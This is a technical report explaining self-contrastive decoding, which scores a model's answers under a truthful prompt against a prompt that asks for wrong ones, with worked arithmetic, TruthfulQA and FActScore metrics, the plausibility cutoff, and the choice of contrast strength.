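# Self-contrastive decoding for truthfulness: scoring answers against a prompt that asks for wrong ones

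## How language models choose answers, and why the likeliest answer can be false

A language model is a program that continues text, and for some questions the most likely continuation is a popular myth. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The second-largest answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Self-contrastive decoding prompts one model twice with the same question, once for a true answer (the correct framing) and once for a false answer (the incorrect framing). It then scores answers higher if they are likely under the correct framing and unlikely under the incorrect one, without changing the model's weights.

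The hope is that "seven years of bad luck" is even more likely when the prompt asks for a falsehood, so that comparing the two prompts counts against that answer. Most published tests of the idea use open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

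$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by $d$, the first token is $e^d$ times as probable.

The simplest way to produce text from these probabilities is greedy decoding: take the most probable token, add it to the text, and repeat. Under this rule a close second place counts for nothing. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, give an example from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They asked for the official language of a Frenchman's country. Before they intervened, the logit for "French" was 19.3 and the logit for "English" 12.2, which makes "French" more than a thousand times as probable. Then they added a made-up statement that the official language of France is English, with a prompt to go by what the text said. The logits moved to 17.578 and 17.062. "French"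 was now only about 1.7 times as probable, a huge shift, and greedy decoding still produced "French". (The test was of obedience to a supplied text, so the answer they wanted was the false one. The arithmetic is the same when the answer in second place is true.)

The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. These products get very small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely answer. Subtracting one log-probability from another gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and every contrast method below is based on a ratio of this kind.

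### Where the myths come from

These calculations don't measure truth. Training pushes a model to give high probability to text like what people write, and people have written a lot about broken mirrors bringing bad luck. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely because they are common in the training text. If this is right, a model that learns its training text better should repeat more myths, and they saw this in 2021. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the share of true answers fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion.

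The models may have answered wrongly because the questions were oddly worded. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, removing the myth but keeping the form. The largest GPT-3 answered that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck, but when asked about a white cat, it answered that it had no comment. Larger models did better on the edited questions, so odd wording cannot be the main cause. The decline in truthfulness with model size has not lasted, though. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a later post from the benchmark's creators, reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models and attributes this partly to training that targets truthfulness directly.

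Changing the prompt, without changing the weights, can make a model much more or less truthful, and self-contrastive decoding uses this difference by comparing two prompts. With the default prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions. A "harmful" prompt, which contained sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist, lowered that to 12.5%, and a "helpful" prompt, which warned against common myths, raised it to 58.1%.

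The 58.1% figure overstates how much the helpful prompt improved the answers. The prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and the benchmark counts that reply as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so much of the apparent gain came from the model declining to answer. These percentages don't show whether a model that repeats a myth also holds the true answer in some recoverable form, which is often called hidden knowledge.

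### Two ways to score a multiple-choice option

Researchers often test a model on fixed options instead of having it write its own answers, because they can then calculate the result directly from the model's probabilities. They do this in two ways.

In text scoring, researchers append the full text of each option to the question and add up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. The option with the highest sum is the model's answer. In letter scoring, they list all the options in the prompt with letters in front and compare only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) uses text scoring for TruthfulQA and letter scoring for MMLU, a large exam-style test with four options per question.

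The choice of scoring method affects the results. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested letter scoring, text scoring and three other methods on questions about irony, metaphor and other non-literal language. They used four models of 3 to 175 billion parameters. Letter scoring beat text scoring for three of the models, but text scoring did better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Scores from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

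Text scoring favors short answers because every extra token adds a negative log-probability to the sum. Sun shows a TruthfulQA question on which Llama 3 8B gave a four-token false answer a higher score than all three true answers, which had 9, 11 and 13 tokens. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens.

### Why the most probable option need not be the best one

A model can also favor a worse answer when the options are the same length. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The sensible choice is "whirlpool bath". But a model spreads its probability over every string it could write, and most of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool bath"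 is a rare phrase and gets little probability, so a common but unsuitable option can score higher.

Their correction asks how much the question raises an option's probability above its usual level. To estimate the usual level they score the option again after a neutral prompt, a short string with the question taken out:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{question}) - \log P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

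GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" as a continuation of "The bar closed because". But "it was crowded" is likely after any "because". Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after the neutral prompt, which is just "because", gave "it was 3 AM" the higher score.

Wording can also strongly affect an answer's probability. In the same example, "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first answer was more than fifty times as likely as the second, though they mean practically the same thing.

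On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It was the best scoring rule, or tied for best, on 62.5% of the sixteen test sets. But on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers there are often stock phrases, which the correction penalizes for their familiar wording.

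The evidence for their explanation is weaker than the evidence for their correction. They tested the explanation by reversing a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that the model scored the same sentence after each possible cause. Different wordings can't compete when there is only one string to score, so plain probability should do better than before. It did better for four of the eight model sizes and worse for three, including the largest. The subtraction helps, but competition between wordings may not be the only reason.

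Dividing by an answer's probability under a neutral prompt also fails to correct for myths. The phrase "seven years of bad luck" is unlikely after most questions but much more likely after one about a broken mirror, and this correction gives high scores to answers whose probability rises that much. To lower the myth's score, the second prompt has to make the myth likely, which is the purpose of the incorrect framing.

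### TruthfulQA and its three multiple-choice scores

Most work in this area reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would answer them falsely. They selected 437 of them by testing questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, which makes the set harder for that model than for others. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. A human participant with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time. As a multiple-choice test, TruthfulQA has some known weaknesses, including options that can be recognized as right or wrong without knowing the answer.

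There are three scores, MC1, MC2 and MC3, and a small example keeps them apart. Suppose a model gives the reference answers to the mirror question these (invented) probabilities:

| Reference answer | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror breaks into pieces | true, marked as best | 0.008 |
| You may cut yourself on the glass | true | 0.012 |
| You need a new mirror | true | 0.002 |
| You have seven years of bad luck | false | 0.010 |
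| A spirit escapes from the glass | false | 0.008 |

MC1 is 1 if the best answer scores above every false one and 0 otherwise. Here the best answer scores 0.008 and a false one scores 0.010, so MC1 is 0. MC2 is the share of probability on the true answers, which is 0.022 out of 0.040, or 0.55. MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false one. Only the answer about cut fingers does, so MC3 is one third. A model's result on each metric is the average over all questions.

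If the probability of the best answer rises from 0.008 to 0.011, MC1 goes from 0 to 1, MC3 doubles to two thirds, and MC2 rises only slightly, to 0.58. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) call MC1 a "winner takes all" metric for this reason and regard the other two as steadier.

MC2 depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Multiplying every log-probability in the original table by ten raises MC2 from 0.55 to 0.85 but leaves MC1 and MC3 unchanged, because the ranking is the same. A contrast method replaces log-probabilities with differences between them, which are on a new scale, so it can change MC2 without choosing better answers. Sun multiplies a trained classifier's scores by 300 before computing MC2 and notes that this has no effect on the rank-based scores. In Chuang and colleagues' results, a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model gained nearly 13 points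 on MC2, from 49.5 to 62.3, but lost a point on MC1. A large gain on MC2 alone is therefore weak evidence that a model picks true answers more often.

Papers define these metrics differently. In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), MC2 is the proportion of questions on which the true answers together get more probability than the false ones, and MC3 is the proportion on which every true answer scores higher than every false one. By those definitions, the example in the table above would score 1 on MC2 and 0 on MC3. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines MC2 as a share of probability, as Sun does, and this report uses that definition from here on.

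### FActScore, for longer answers

Multiple-choice scores cannot deal with a paragraph that is partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built a measure for that case. They ask a model for a person's biography and break the text into short statements with one piece of information each, which they call atomic facts. Then they check each statement against Wikipedia. The score is simple:

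$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{number of facts that the source supports}}{\text{number of facts in the text}}$$

and they average it over all the biographies that the model agreed to write. In their human evaluation ChatGPT reached 58% and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, 42%. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Checking by hand cost about four dollars per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

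FActScore measures precision, the share of a text's facts that are supported, regardless of how much the text covers. A biography with two supported facts out of three scores 66.7%, the same as one with twenty out of thirty. A model that writes less, or declines to write about people it knows little about, can raise its score without learning or recalling anything more. A decoding method that shortens answers will therefore look better than it is unless the number of facts is reported with the score.

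### From self-debiasing to two prompts on one model

The idea of asking a model for bad text in order to avoid it is older than its use for truthfulness. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used it to try to keep models from writing toxic text. They computed the probabilities of the next word twice, once after the plain input and once after the same input with an introduction saying, for instance, that the following text contains a threat. The introduction encourages the unwanted text, so if it makes a word more probable, their algorithm scales down that word's probability after the plain input. Other words keep their weight.

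The scheme can work only if the model can tell the bad text from the rest, and that ability depended on model size. When asked whether a text had one of six unpleasant attributes, the smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance, while an 11-billion-parameter T5 model was right 87.3% of the time on average.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, contrasted a large model with a small one. They noticed that a large model's failures, such as repetition, tend to be worse in a small model. So they subtracted the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's, and allowed only tokens to which the large model gave a reasonably high probability. In their example, greedy decoding repeats "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" from the text, while the subtraction picks "1961", a correct continuation, despite its probability of only 0.1 under the large model. Their main pairing was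 an OPT model with 13 billion parameters and one with 125 million.

Li and colleagues aimed for coherent and varied prose, and measured those qualities. A small model's scores seem a poor choice to subtract when the goal is to avoid myths. In the mirror example, the largest GPT-3 model gave the superstition, while the smallest only repeated the question as a statement. Subtracting the small model's scores there could give the myth a better score than before.

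Two later lines of work drop the second model. Chuang and colleagues contrast the final layer of a model with one of its earlier layers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, keep the whole model and change the instruction. Their method combines the two prompts of self-debiasing with the subtraction of contrastive decoding. They tried a range of altered instructions, some with random words inserted, and the one that asked for the opposite of the task gave the largest gains most consistently. Bi and colleagues generalise this to a pair of opposed prompts for any desired behaviour, and test the honesty version on TruthfulQA and FActScore.

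In their French and English case, a small subtraction can be enough to change the answer. "French" led "English" by 0.516 under the prompt that favoured the supplied text. If "French" led by about 7 under the opposite prompt, as it did before they intervened, subtracting a tenth of that second lead from the first would put "English" ahead.

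## The scoring rule, step by step

The tenth in that example is the contrast strength, β. Write $p_+$ for the model's probabilities under the correct framing and $p_-$ for its probabilities under the incorrect framing. The score of an answer $y$ is then

$$S(y) = \log p_+(y) - \beta \log p_-(y)$$

and the method picks the answer with the highest score. At β = 0 the incorrect framing drops out and the model's likeliest answer wins as usual. Log-probabilities are negative, so subtracting one raises the score, and the rise is larger the less likely the answer is under the incorrect framing.

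### When the truth overtakes the myth

Take a true answer A and a myth B, and suppose B is ahead under the correct framing. (If A is already ahead, there is nothing to repair and the contrast can only do harm.) A wins if S(A) is greater than S(B), and moving the terms around gives

$$\beta \ln\frac{p_-(B)}{p_-(A)} > \ln\frac{p_+(B)}{p_+(A)}$$

The left side is the myth's lead over the truth under the incorrect framing, multiplied by β, and the right side is its lead under the correct framing. At β = 0.5, a myth that is twice as likely as the truth under the correct framing must be more than four times as likely under the incorrect one for the truth to score higher. At β = 0.2 it must be more than 32 times as likely, so small values of β change few answers.

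Suppose the model answers the mirror question by letter, with A for "the glass breaks" and B for "seven years of bad luck". The table shows three ways the model might react to the incorrect framing, with invented probabilities and the resulting scores at β = 0.5.

| Reaction to the incorrect framing | $p_+$(A) | $p_+$(B) | $p_-$(A) | $p_-$(B) | S(A) | S(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the myth as the false answer | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
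| Ignores the request | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.46 | −0.51 | −0.41 |
| Treats the myth as true, gives A as the false answer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.05 | 0.79 |

When the model gives the myth as its false answer, the truth scores −1.05 + 1.15 = 0.10 and the myth scores −0.80 + 0.26 = −0.54, so the truth ranks higher. Any β above 0.14 would give the same ranking.

If the model completely ignored the request for a wrong answer, the two framings would give the same probabilities and the score would be $(1-\beta)\log p_+(y)$. For any β below 1, this keeps the answers in the same order as $p_+$, so the myth stays ahead. A good reason to keep β below 1 is that every answer would tie at β = 1, and above 1 the order would reverse, putting the least likely answer first.

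When the model treats the myth as true, the contrast increases the myth's lead from 1.95 to 2.84, and raising β increases it further. The rule favors answers that the model considers unlikely when asked for a falsehood, so it can only work as well as the model separates true answers from false ones.

For β between 0 and 1, the truth can overtake the myth only if the myth's lead is larger under the incorrect framing than under the correct one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, derive the same condition for models that answer questions about images, and measure how often it holds. They took 2,000 photographs, asked which of five objects was in each, and checked whether the contrast raised the correct object's score relative to the others. One of the methods they tested adds a disruptive instruction to the second prompt, much like the incorrect framing. With the 7-billion-parameter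 LLaVA-1.5, this method shifted the scores in the right direction on 93.6% of questions, and accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.5%. With the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, it did so on only 5.6%, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. So the same method can help one model and harm another, and you can't predict which from the formula alone.

### The plausibility cutoff

The subtraction can also wrongly favor a token that is unlikely under both prompts if it is much less likely under the incorrect framing. Suppose the mirror example includes a stray token, unrelated to the question, with a probability of 0.001 under the correct framing and 0.0000001 under the incorrect one. At β = 0.5 its score is −6.91 + 8.06 = 1.15, well above the true answer's 0.10.

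This happens with real models too. In the example about Hawaii, Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary was "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower.

Their remedy, which most later methods copy, is the plausibility cutoff. Before any subtraction, it drops every token whose probability under the correct framing is below a fraction λ of the top token's:

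$$\text{keep } x \text{ only if } p_+(x) \ge \lambda \max_w p_+(w)$$

Li and colleagues set λ to 0.1. In the mirror example, the top token has a probability of 0.45, so the threshold is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. A and B are both above it, and the stray token is excluded because it falls below.

The cutoff also protects easy tokens. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models split into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so its score after the subtraction is almost zero, and bad continuations score higher. With the cutoff, "orn" is the only candidate left. Whenever the top token has a probability above 1/(1+λ), which is about 0.91 for λ = 0.1, no other token passes the cutoff and the contrast has no effect at that step.

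The cutoff also protects myths that the model is confident in. With λ = 0.1, the contrast can never replace a false token with a true one if the false token is more than ten times as likely. In the earlier example from Bi and colleagues, "English" became a candidate only after the first prompt had brought its probability close to that of "French". Applying the cutoff literally to fixed multiple-choice answers would give a true answer a score of minus infinity if it contained a single unusual word.

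The cutoff also complicates experiments because it can improve results on its own. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested three contrast methods on models that caption images. They also produced captions by ordinary sampling (drawing each token at random according to its probability), by greedy decoding, and by sampling with the cutoff but no subtraction. The higher they set the cutoff, the more the sampled captions resembled the greedy ones, and greedy decoding by itself accounted for most of the reported gains. When they replaced the subtracted term with random noise of similar size, the captions scored as well or better. Chen and colleagues likewise found that turning on the cutoff, without changing the contrast, reduced the number of imaginary objects in captions for all four methods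 they tried.

These results are about images, so they provide little evidence about whether a prompt that asks for false answers carries a useful signal in text. But they do show that a fair comparison for sampling with a contrast and a cutoff must include sampling with the cutoff alone. Greedy decoding doesn't need this extra comparison, because the top token always survives the cutoff, so the cutoff alone never changes which token the model picks.

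### What the score measures

Suppose β = 1 and a fair coin flip decides which framing the model gets. If you see only the answer, then by Bayes' rule the odds that the model had the correct framing are $p_+(y)/p_-(y)$, and the score is the logarithm of those odds. In the mirror example where the model gives the myth as its false answer, the odds are 3.5 to 1 when the answer is the truth and 0.75 to 1 when it is the myth. The stray token gives odds of 10,000 to 1, which makes it excellent evidence about which prompt the model received, even though it is useless as an answer.

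For other values of β the score is a weighted average:

$$S(y) = (1-\beta)\,\log p_+(y) + \beta\,\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

At β = 0.5, half of the score is the ordinary log-probability and half is evidence about the framing. The ordinary log-probability usefully favors fluent and common answers, but it also favors common myths.

Bi and colleagues describe their subtraction as mathematically equivalent to maximizing the mutual information between a token and the positive prompt, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. At β = 1, the two do rank tokens in the same order if the positive and negative prompts are equally likely. Their experiments use β = 0.5, where a token's ordinary log-probability counts as much as the contrast between the two prompts.

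### The link to classifier-free guidance

Many papers write the rule differently:

$$(1+\gamma)\log p_+(y) - \gamma \log p_-(y)$$

Dividing by 1 + γ gives $\log p_+(y) - \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\log p_-(y)$, and dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. So this form ranks answers exactly as the original rule does with

$$\beta = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

A γ of 1 corresponds to β = 0.5, and a γ of 3 to β = 0.75. β stays below 1 however large γ gets, so this form can't reverse the order of the answers when the model ignores the incorrect framing.

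The symbol β does not mean the same thing in every paper, so its values are easy to misread when comparing them. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), which contrasts a finetuned model with the base model it came from, uses the form with 1 + γ but calls the strength β, so its β = 1 equals β = 0.5 in this report. It takes the form from work on reasoning by O'Brien and Lewis, and notes that Li and colleagues used the plain difference of log-probabilities, which is β = 1 in this report.

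The same formula comes up in classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought to language models. They wanted text that sticks closely to its prompt. Start with the probability of a text $w$ without the prompt, and multiply it by how strongly the text points to the prompt $c$, raised to a power $g$:

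$$\hat{P}(w) \propto P(w)\, P(c \mid w)^g$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid w)$ is proportional to $P(w \mid c)/P(w)$, so we can estimate it without a separate classifier. Substituting this ratio gives $P(w \mid c)^g / P(w)^{g-1}$. If we replace the unprompted model with the same model under a negative prompt, meaning a prompt to steer away from, and take logarithms, we get $g \log p_+ - (g-1)\log p_-$. This is the form above with $g = 1 + \gamma$. Self-contrastive decoding is therefore classifier-free guidance with a request for a false answer as the negative prompt.

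Most of Sanchez and colleagues' question-answering tests used $g$ = 1.5, or β = 1/3, and contrasted the full prompt with only its last token. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, its score fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the three larger LLaMA models also scored lower. This contrast favors words that depend on the prompt, which helps when the passage contains the answer but seems to hurt somewhat when the model has to recall it from memory. Since the formula alone doesn't make a model more truthful, any gain in truthfulness has to come from the choice of second prompt.

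The extra factor of 1 + γ matters when the model samples its tokens, because larger gaps between scores make the draw less random. Where the framings agree, the plain form at β = 0.5 halves the gaps and so makes sampling more random, while the form with γ leaves them unchanged. The factor also changes MC2, so two papers can report different MC2 scores even if their versions of the rule rank every answer identically.

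### Writing an answer with two prompts

So far the answers were given. To write a new one, Bi and colleagues apply the rule one token at a time:

1. Run the model twice, on the question with the correct framing and on the question with the incorrect framing, each followed by the answer so far.
2. Drop the tokens that fall below the plausibility cutoff under the correct framing.
3. For each remaining token, subtract β times its log-probability under the incorrect framing from its log-probability under the correct one.
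4. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax and choose a token.
5. Add that token to both texts, and repeat.

The last step adds the same token to both texts, so the model never writes out its own false answer under the incorrect framing. The method uses that framing only to find which next tokens it makes more likely. If each prompt kept its own token, the two texts would soon be different sentences, and subtracting the probabilities of their next words would be meaningless. Because the answer so far is the same in both, the token scores add up to the score of the whole answer.

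An answer's score is the sum of its token scores, but choosing the highest-scoring token at each step may not produce the highest-scoring answer, because an answer with a high total can start with a token that scores poorly. Li and colleagues note that searching over all possible texts is intractable, so they keep the five best partial texts at each step instead of one.

The contrast also has to act at the token where the true and false answers diverge. "You may cut yourself on the glass" and "You have seven years of bad luck" both start with "You", so the score of that token doesn't favor either answer. They diverge at the next token, "may" or "have". After that, the myth is hard to stop. By the time the text reads "You have seven years of bad", the word "luck" is nearly certain under either framing, and the cutoff will probably leave no alternative.

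Scoring complete answers avoids this problem because it compares totals. It also weakens the bias toward short answers. When the two framings give a token roughly the same probability, that token adds about $(1-\beta)\log p_+$ to the total, so at β = 0.5 each extra token of this kind lowers the total by about half as much as it would in ordinary text scoring.

Running the model twice slows decoding. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Bi and colleagues measured 65 milliseconds per token, compared with 36 for ordinary decoding. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, decoding took 1.65 times as long.

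### How strong the contrast should be

Most of the evidence suggests that β works best near the middle of the range from 0 to 1. Bi and colleagues tried three values on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and the average of its three TruthfulQA scores was 39.59 at β = 0.2, 46.84 at 0.5 and 44.87 at 0.8. Scores on their tests of following a supplied text and resisting harmful requests also peaked at 0.5.

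*Decoding by Factual Prompts and Hallucination Prompts Improves Factuality* (2024) reports the same optimum for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. MC1, MC2 and MC3 all rose as β increased to 0.5, then fell. Their agreement is useful because a peak in MC2 alone would be weak evidence. The paper recommends keeping β at 1 or lower so that the negative prompt doesn't get too much weight.

This is weak evidence for 0.5 as a general rule. Each result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and Bi and colleagues tested only three values of β. They also seem to have compared those values on the same questions they used for their main result, since 46.84 is exactly the average of the three main scores. That would slightly overstate the gain at 0.5. A careful user would choose β on a separate set of questions.

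*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different goal, which was to make models answer from a supplied passage. It contrasted an instruction to do so with one to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Some passages were counterfactual, meaning that they contradicted what the models had learned, and others were ordinary. The paper tested the form with γ at six strengths on six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the change in score on the test questions, in points, compared with plain sampling.

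| γ | Equivalent β | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.67 | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +4.2 | −4.3 |
| 8 | 0.89 | −7.7 | −15.3 |

The best contrast strength, β, depends on how many answers need to change. On ordinary passages, where the models were already mostly right, gains are tiny and end at β = 0.67. On counterfactual passages, more answers need correcting, and gains continue to higher values of β. Scores in both columns collapse as β approaches 1. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues filtered out unlikely tokens after the subtraction, when a stray token may already have a high score.

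Chen and colleagues' image experiments help explain why there is a peak. Raising the strength enlarges every adjustment, right or wrong. When they raised γ from 1 to 3 on LLaVA-1.5 7B, the disruptive instruction, which pushed the right way on 93.6% of questions, improved further, from 77.5% to 83.2%. A method that pushed the right way on 74.7% of questions dropped from 81.5% to 77.2%, and one that did so on 41.6% dropped from 69.2% to 63.3%. So a prompt that reliably draws out false answers should allow a larger β than an erratic one, and a value copied from a paper with different prompts and a different model may not work well.

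General text quality may also limit how strong the contrast can be. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which uses contrastive decoding for a different purpose, found that output quality stayed fairly high at strengths up to 0.5 and dropped sharply above that.

### Is it extrapolation to a larger model?

None of this explains why subtracting one set of predictions from another should improve them. For a large and a small model, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, have an elegant answer. Suppose a token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. If it rises from the small model to the large one, it will be higher still in a model that is larger again. They prove that under this assumption, and with β below 1, subtracting β times the small model's logits gives the logits of a hypothetical larger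 model, up to a constant factor. In the notation used here, the size of that model is

$$\log s_{\text{hypothetical}} = \log s_{\text{large}} + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\log s_{\text{large}} - \log s_{\text{small}}\right)$$

At β = 0.5, models of 13 billion and 125 million parameters would stand in for one of about 1.35 trillion.

The algebra also works for two prompts. The form with γ equals $\log p_+ + \gamma(\log p_+ - \log p_-)$, which starts at the correct framing and moves further away from the incorrect one. But the explanation doesn't carry over from model size to prompts. Model size is a scale with many points, so researchers can train a model of intermediate size and check whether the line is straight. Prompts have no such scale, and there is no reason to think that a prompt "twice as correct" exists or that its logits lie on this line. The contrast also doesn't imitate a larger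 model, since both sets of predictions come from the same model.

Scoring with two prompts shares a weakness of extrapolation that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees, and both the small and the large model give "Bees" a high probability. Only the large one also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", so the subtraction ranks "Invertebrates" first. With two prompts, this can happen whenever a true answer is so obvious that the model gives it even when asked for a falsehood. Suppose the obvious answer has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 under the correct and incorrect framings, and an odd one has 0.10 and 0.005. At β = 0.5, the obvious answer scores 0.03 and the odd one 0.35. A cutoff of 0.1 doesn't remove the odd answer, because its probability of 0.10 is above the resulting threshold of 0.08.

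An account based on errors fits the two prompts better. *EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a logit's error as its difference from the logit of an imaginary ideal model. After the contrast, the error is $(1+\gamma)$ times the stronger model's error minus $\gamma$ times the weaker model's. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the weaker model makes the same errors, only 1.5 times as large. The subtraction then halves the stronger model's error, since 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the weaker model's errors are still 1.5 times as large but unrelated to the stronger model's, the subtraction adds noise, and the typical error becomes 2.5 times the stronger model's. Tao and colleagues therefore contrast two closely related versions of one finetuned model, whose errors should be similar.

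A single model should make even more of the same errors under two prompts, including a bias toward well-known phrases like "seven years of bad luck". If the incorrect framing strengthens that bias, the subtraction removes some of it. The benefit peaks at an intermediate γ. If errors are 1.5 times as large under the incorrect framing, γ = 2 cancels the error completely, and γ = 4 produces an error as large as the original in the opposite direction. But when the model treats the myth as true, asking for a falsehood lowers the myth's probability, whereas the ideal incorrect framing would raise it. The errors under the two prompts then have opposite signs, so the subtraction increases the total error.

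## Writing the prompt that asks for a wrong answer

The incorrect framing should make the model more likely to give the false answers it is already prone to give, and change nothing else about how it answers. Only these false answers can outscore the true one, so lowering the score of any others achieves nothing. Grammar, topic and format have to stay the same because every difference between the two framings affects the score, whether or not it has to do with truth. Suppose the second prompt makes full-sentence answers four times as likely. At β = 0.5, every full-sentence answer then loses ln 4 / 2 = 0.69 from its score, equivalent to halving its probability.

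### Commands, roles and false examples

The simplest way to ask for a wrong answer is a plain command. *Decoding by Factual Prompts and Hallucination Prompts Improves Factuality* (DFHP) used "Your task is to provide incorrect answers to the questions presented." It also tried giving the model the role of an "incorrect artificial intelligence" that gets things wrong on purpose. The prompt from Kim and colleagues is somewhere between a command and a role: "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked. You never get it right."

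Another way is to show the model false worked examples and let it continue the pattern, as the "harmful" prompt for TruthfulQA did. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021) also allows other kinds of poor answer, as long as they occur in the training text. That condition is useful because a model is likely to repeat falsehoods that people really write. Examples also show the model what format to use. DFHP added them for its open-ended tests because the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA didn't keep to the expected style of answer without them.

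False examples may also change the model's answers much more than an instruction does. In DFHP's open-ended test on TruthfulQA, which used a role and examples together, the incorrect framing on its own cut the share of true answers from 26.6% with no prompt to 14.1%. In the multiple-choice test, which used the role without examples, MC1 fell only from 19.0 to 18.6. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is a rough comparison. If I gave the incorrect framing examples, I would give the correct framing the same questions with true answers as a control, so that the contrast doesn't pick up the topics or style of the examples.

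### How much careful wording is worth

DFHP compared its plain command with its role prompt on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, a test in which a model must rank a correct statement above three altered versions of it. FACTOR has one part based on Wikipedia and one based on news.

| LLaMA 7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR Wiki | FACTOR News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct framing alone | 25.5 | 44.1 | 21.2 | 58.6 | 58.3 |
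| Incorrect framing alone (role) | 18.6 | 33.1 | 15.2 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Contrast, plain command | 30.0 | 53.2 | 26.8 | 59.8 | 62.8 |
| Contrast, role | 30.2 | 53.6 | 27.0 | 60.4 | 62.4 |

The role prompt is 0.2 to 0.4 points better on TruthfulQA and 0.4 points worse on FACTOR News. With 817 questions, 0.2 points of MC1 is about two questions, so the elaborate prompt barely helped.

The News column is odder because the incorrect framing barely reduced the model's accuracy in picking the true statement (58.1 against 58.3), yet subtracting it gained four points. Perhaps the prompt shifted the probabilities in a useful direction without often changing which statement came first. Or perhaps the subtraction removed a bias that both prompts share, such as a preference for short or familiar wording, in which case a second prompt that didn't mention wrong answers might have worked too. To tell these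 explanations apart, you could subtract an empty or meaningless prompt instead and see how much of the gain remains.

### Subtracting an empty instruction

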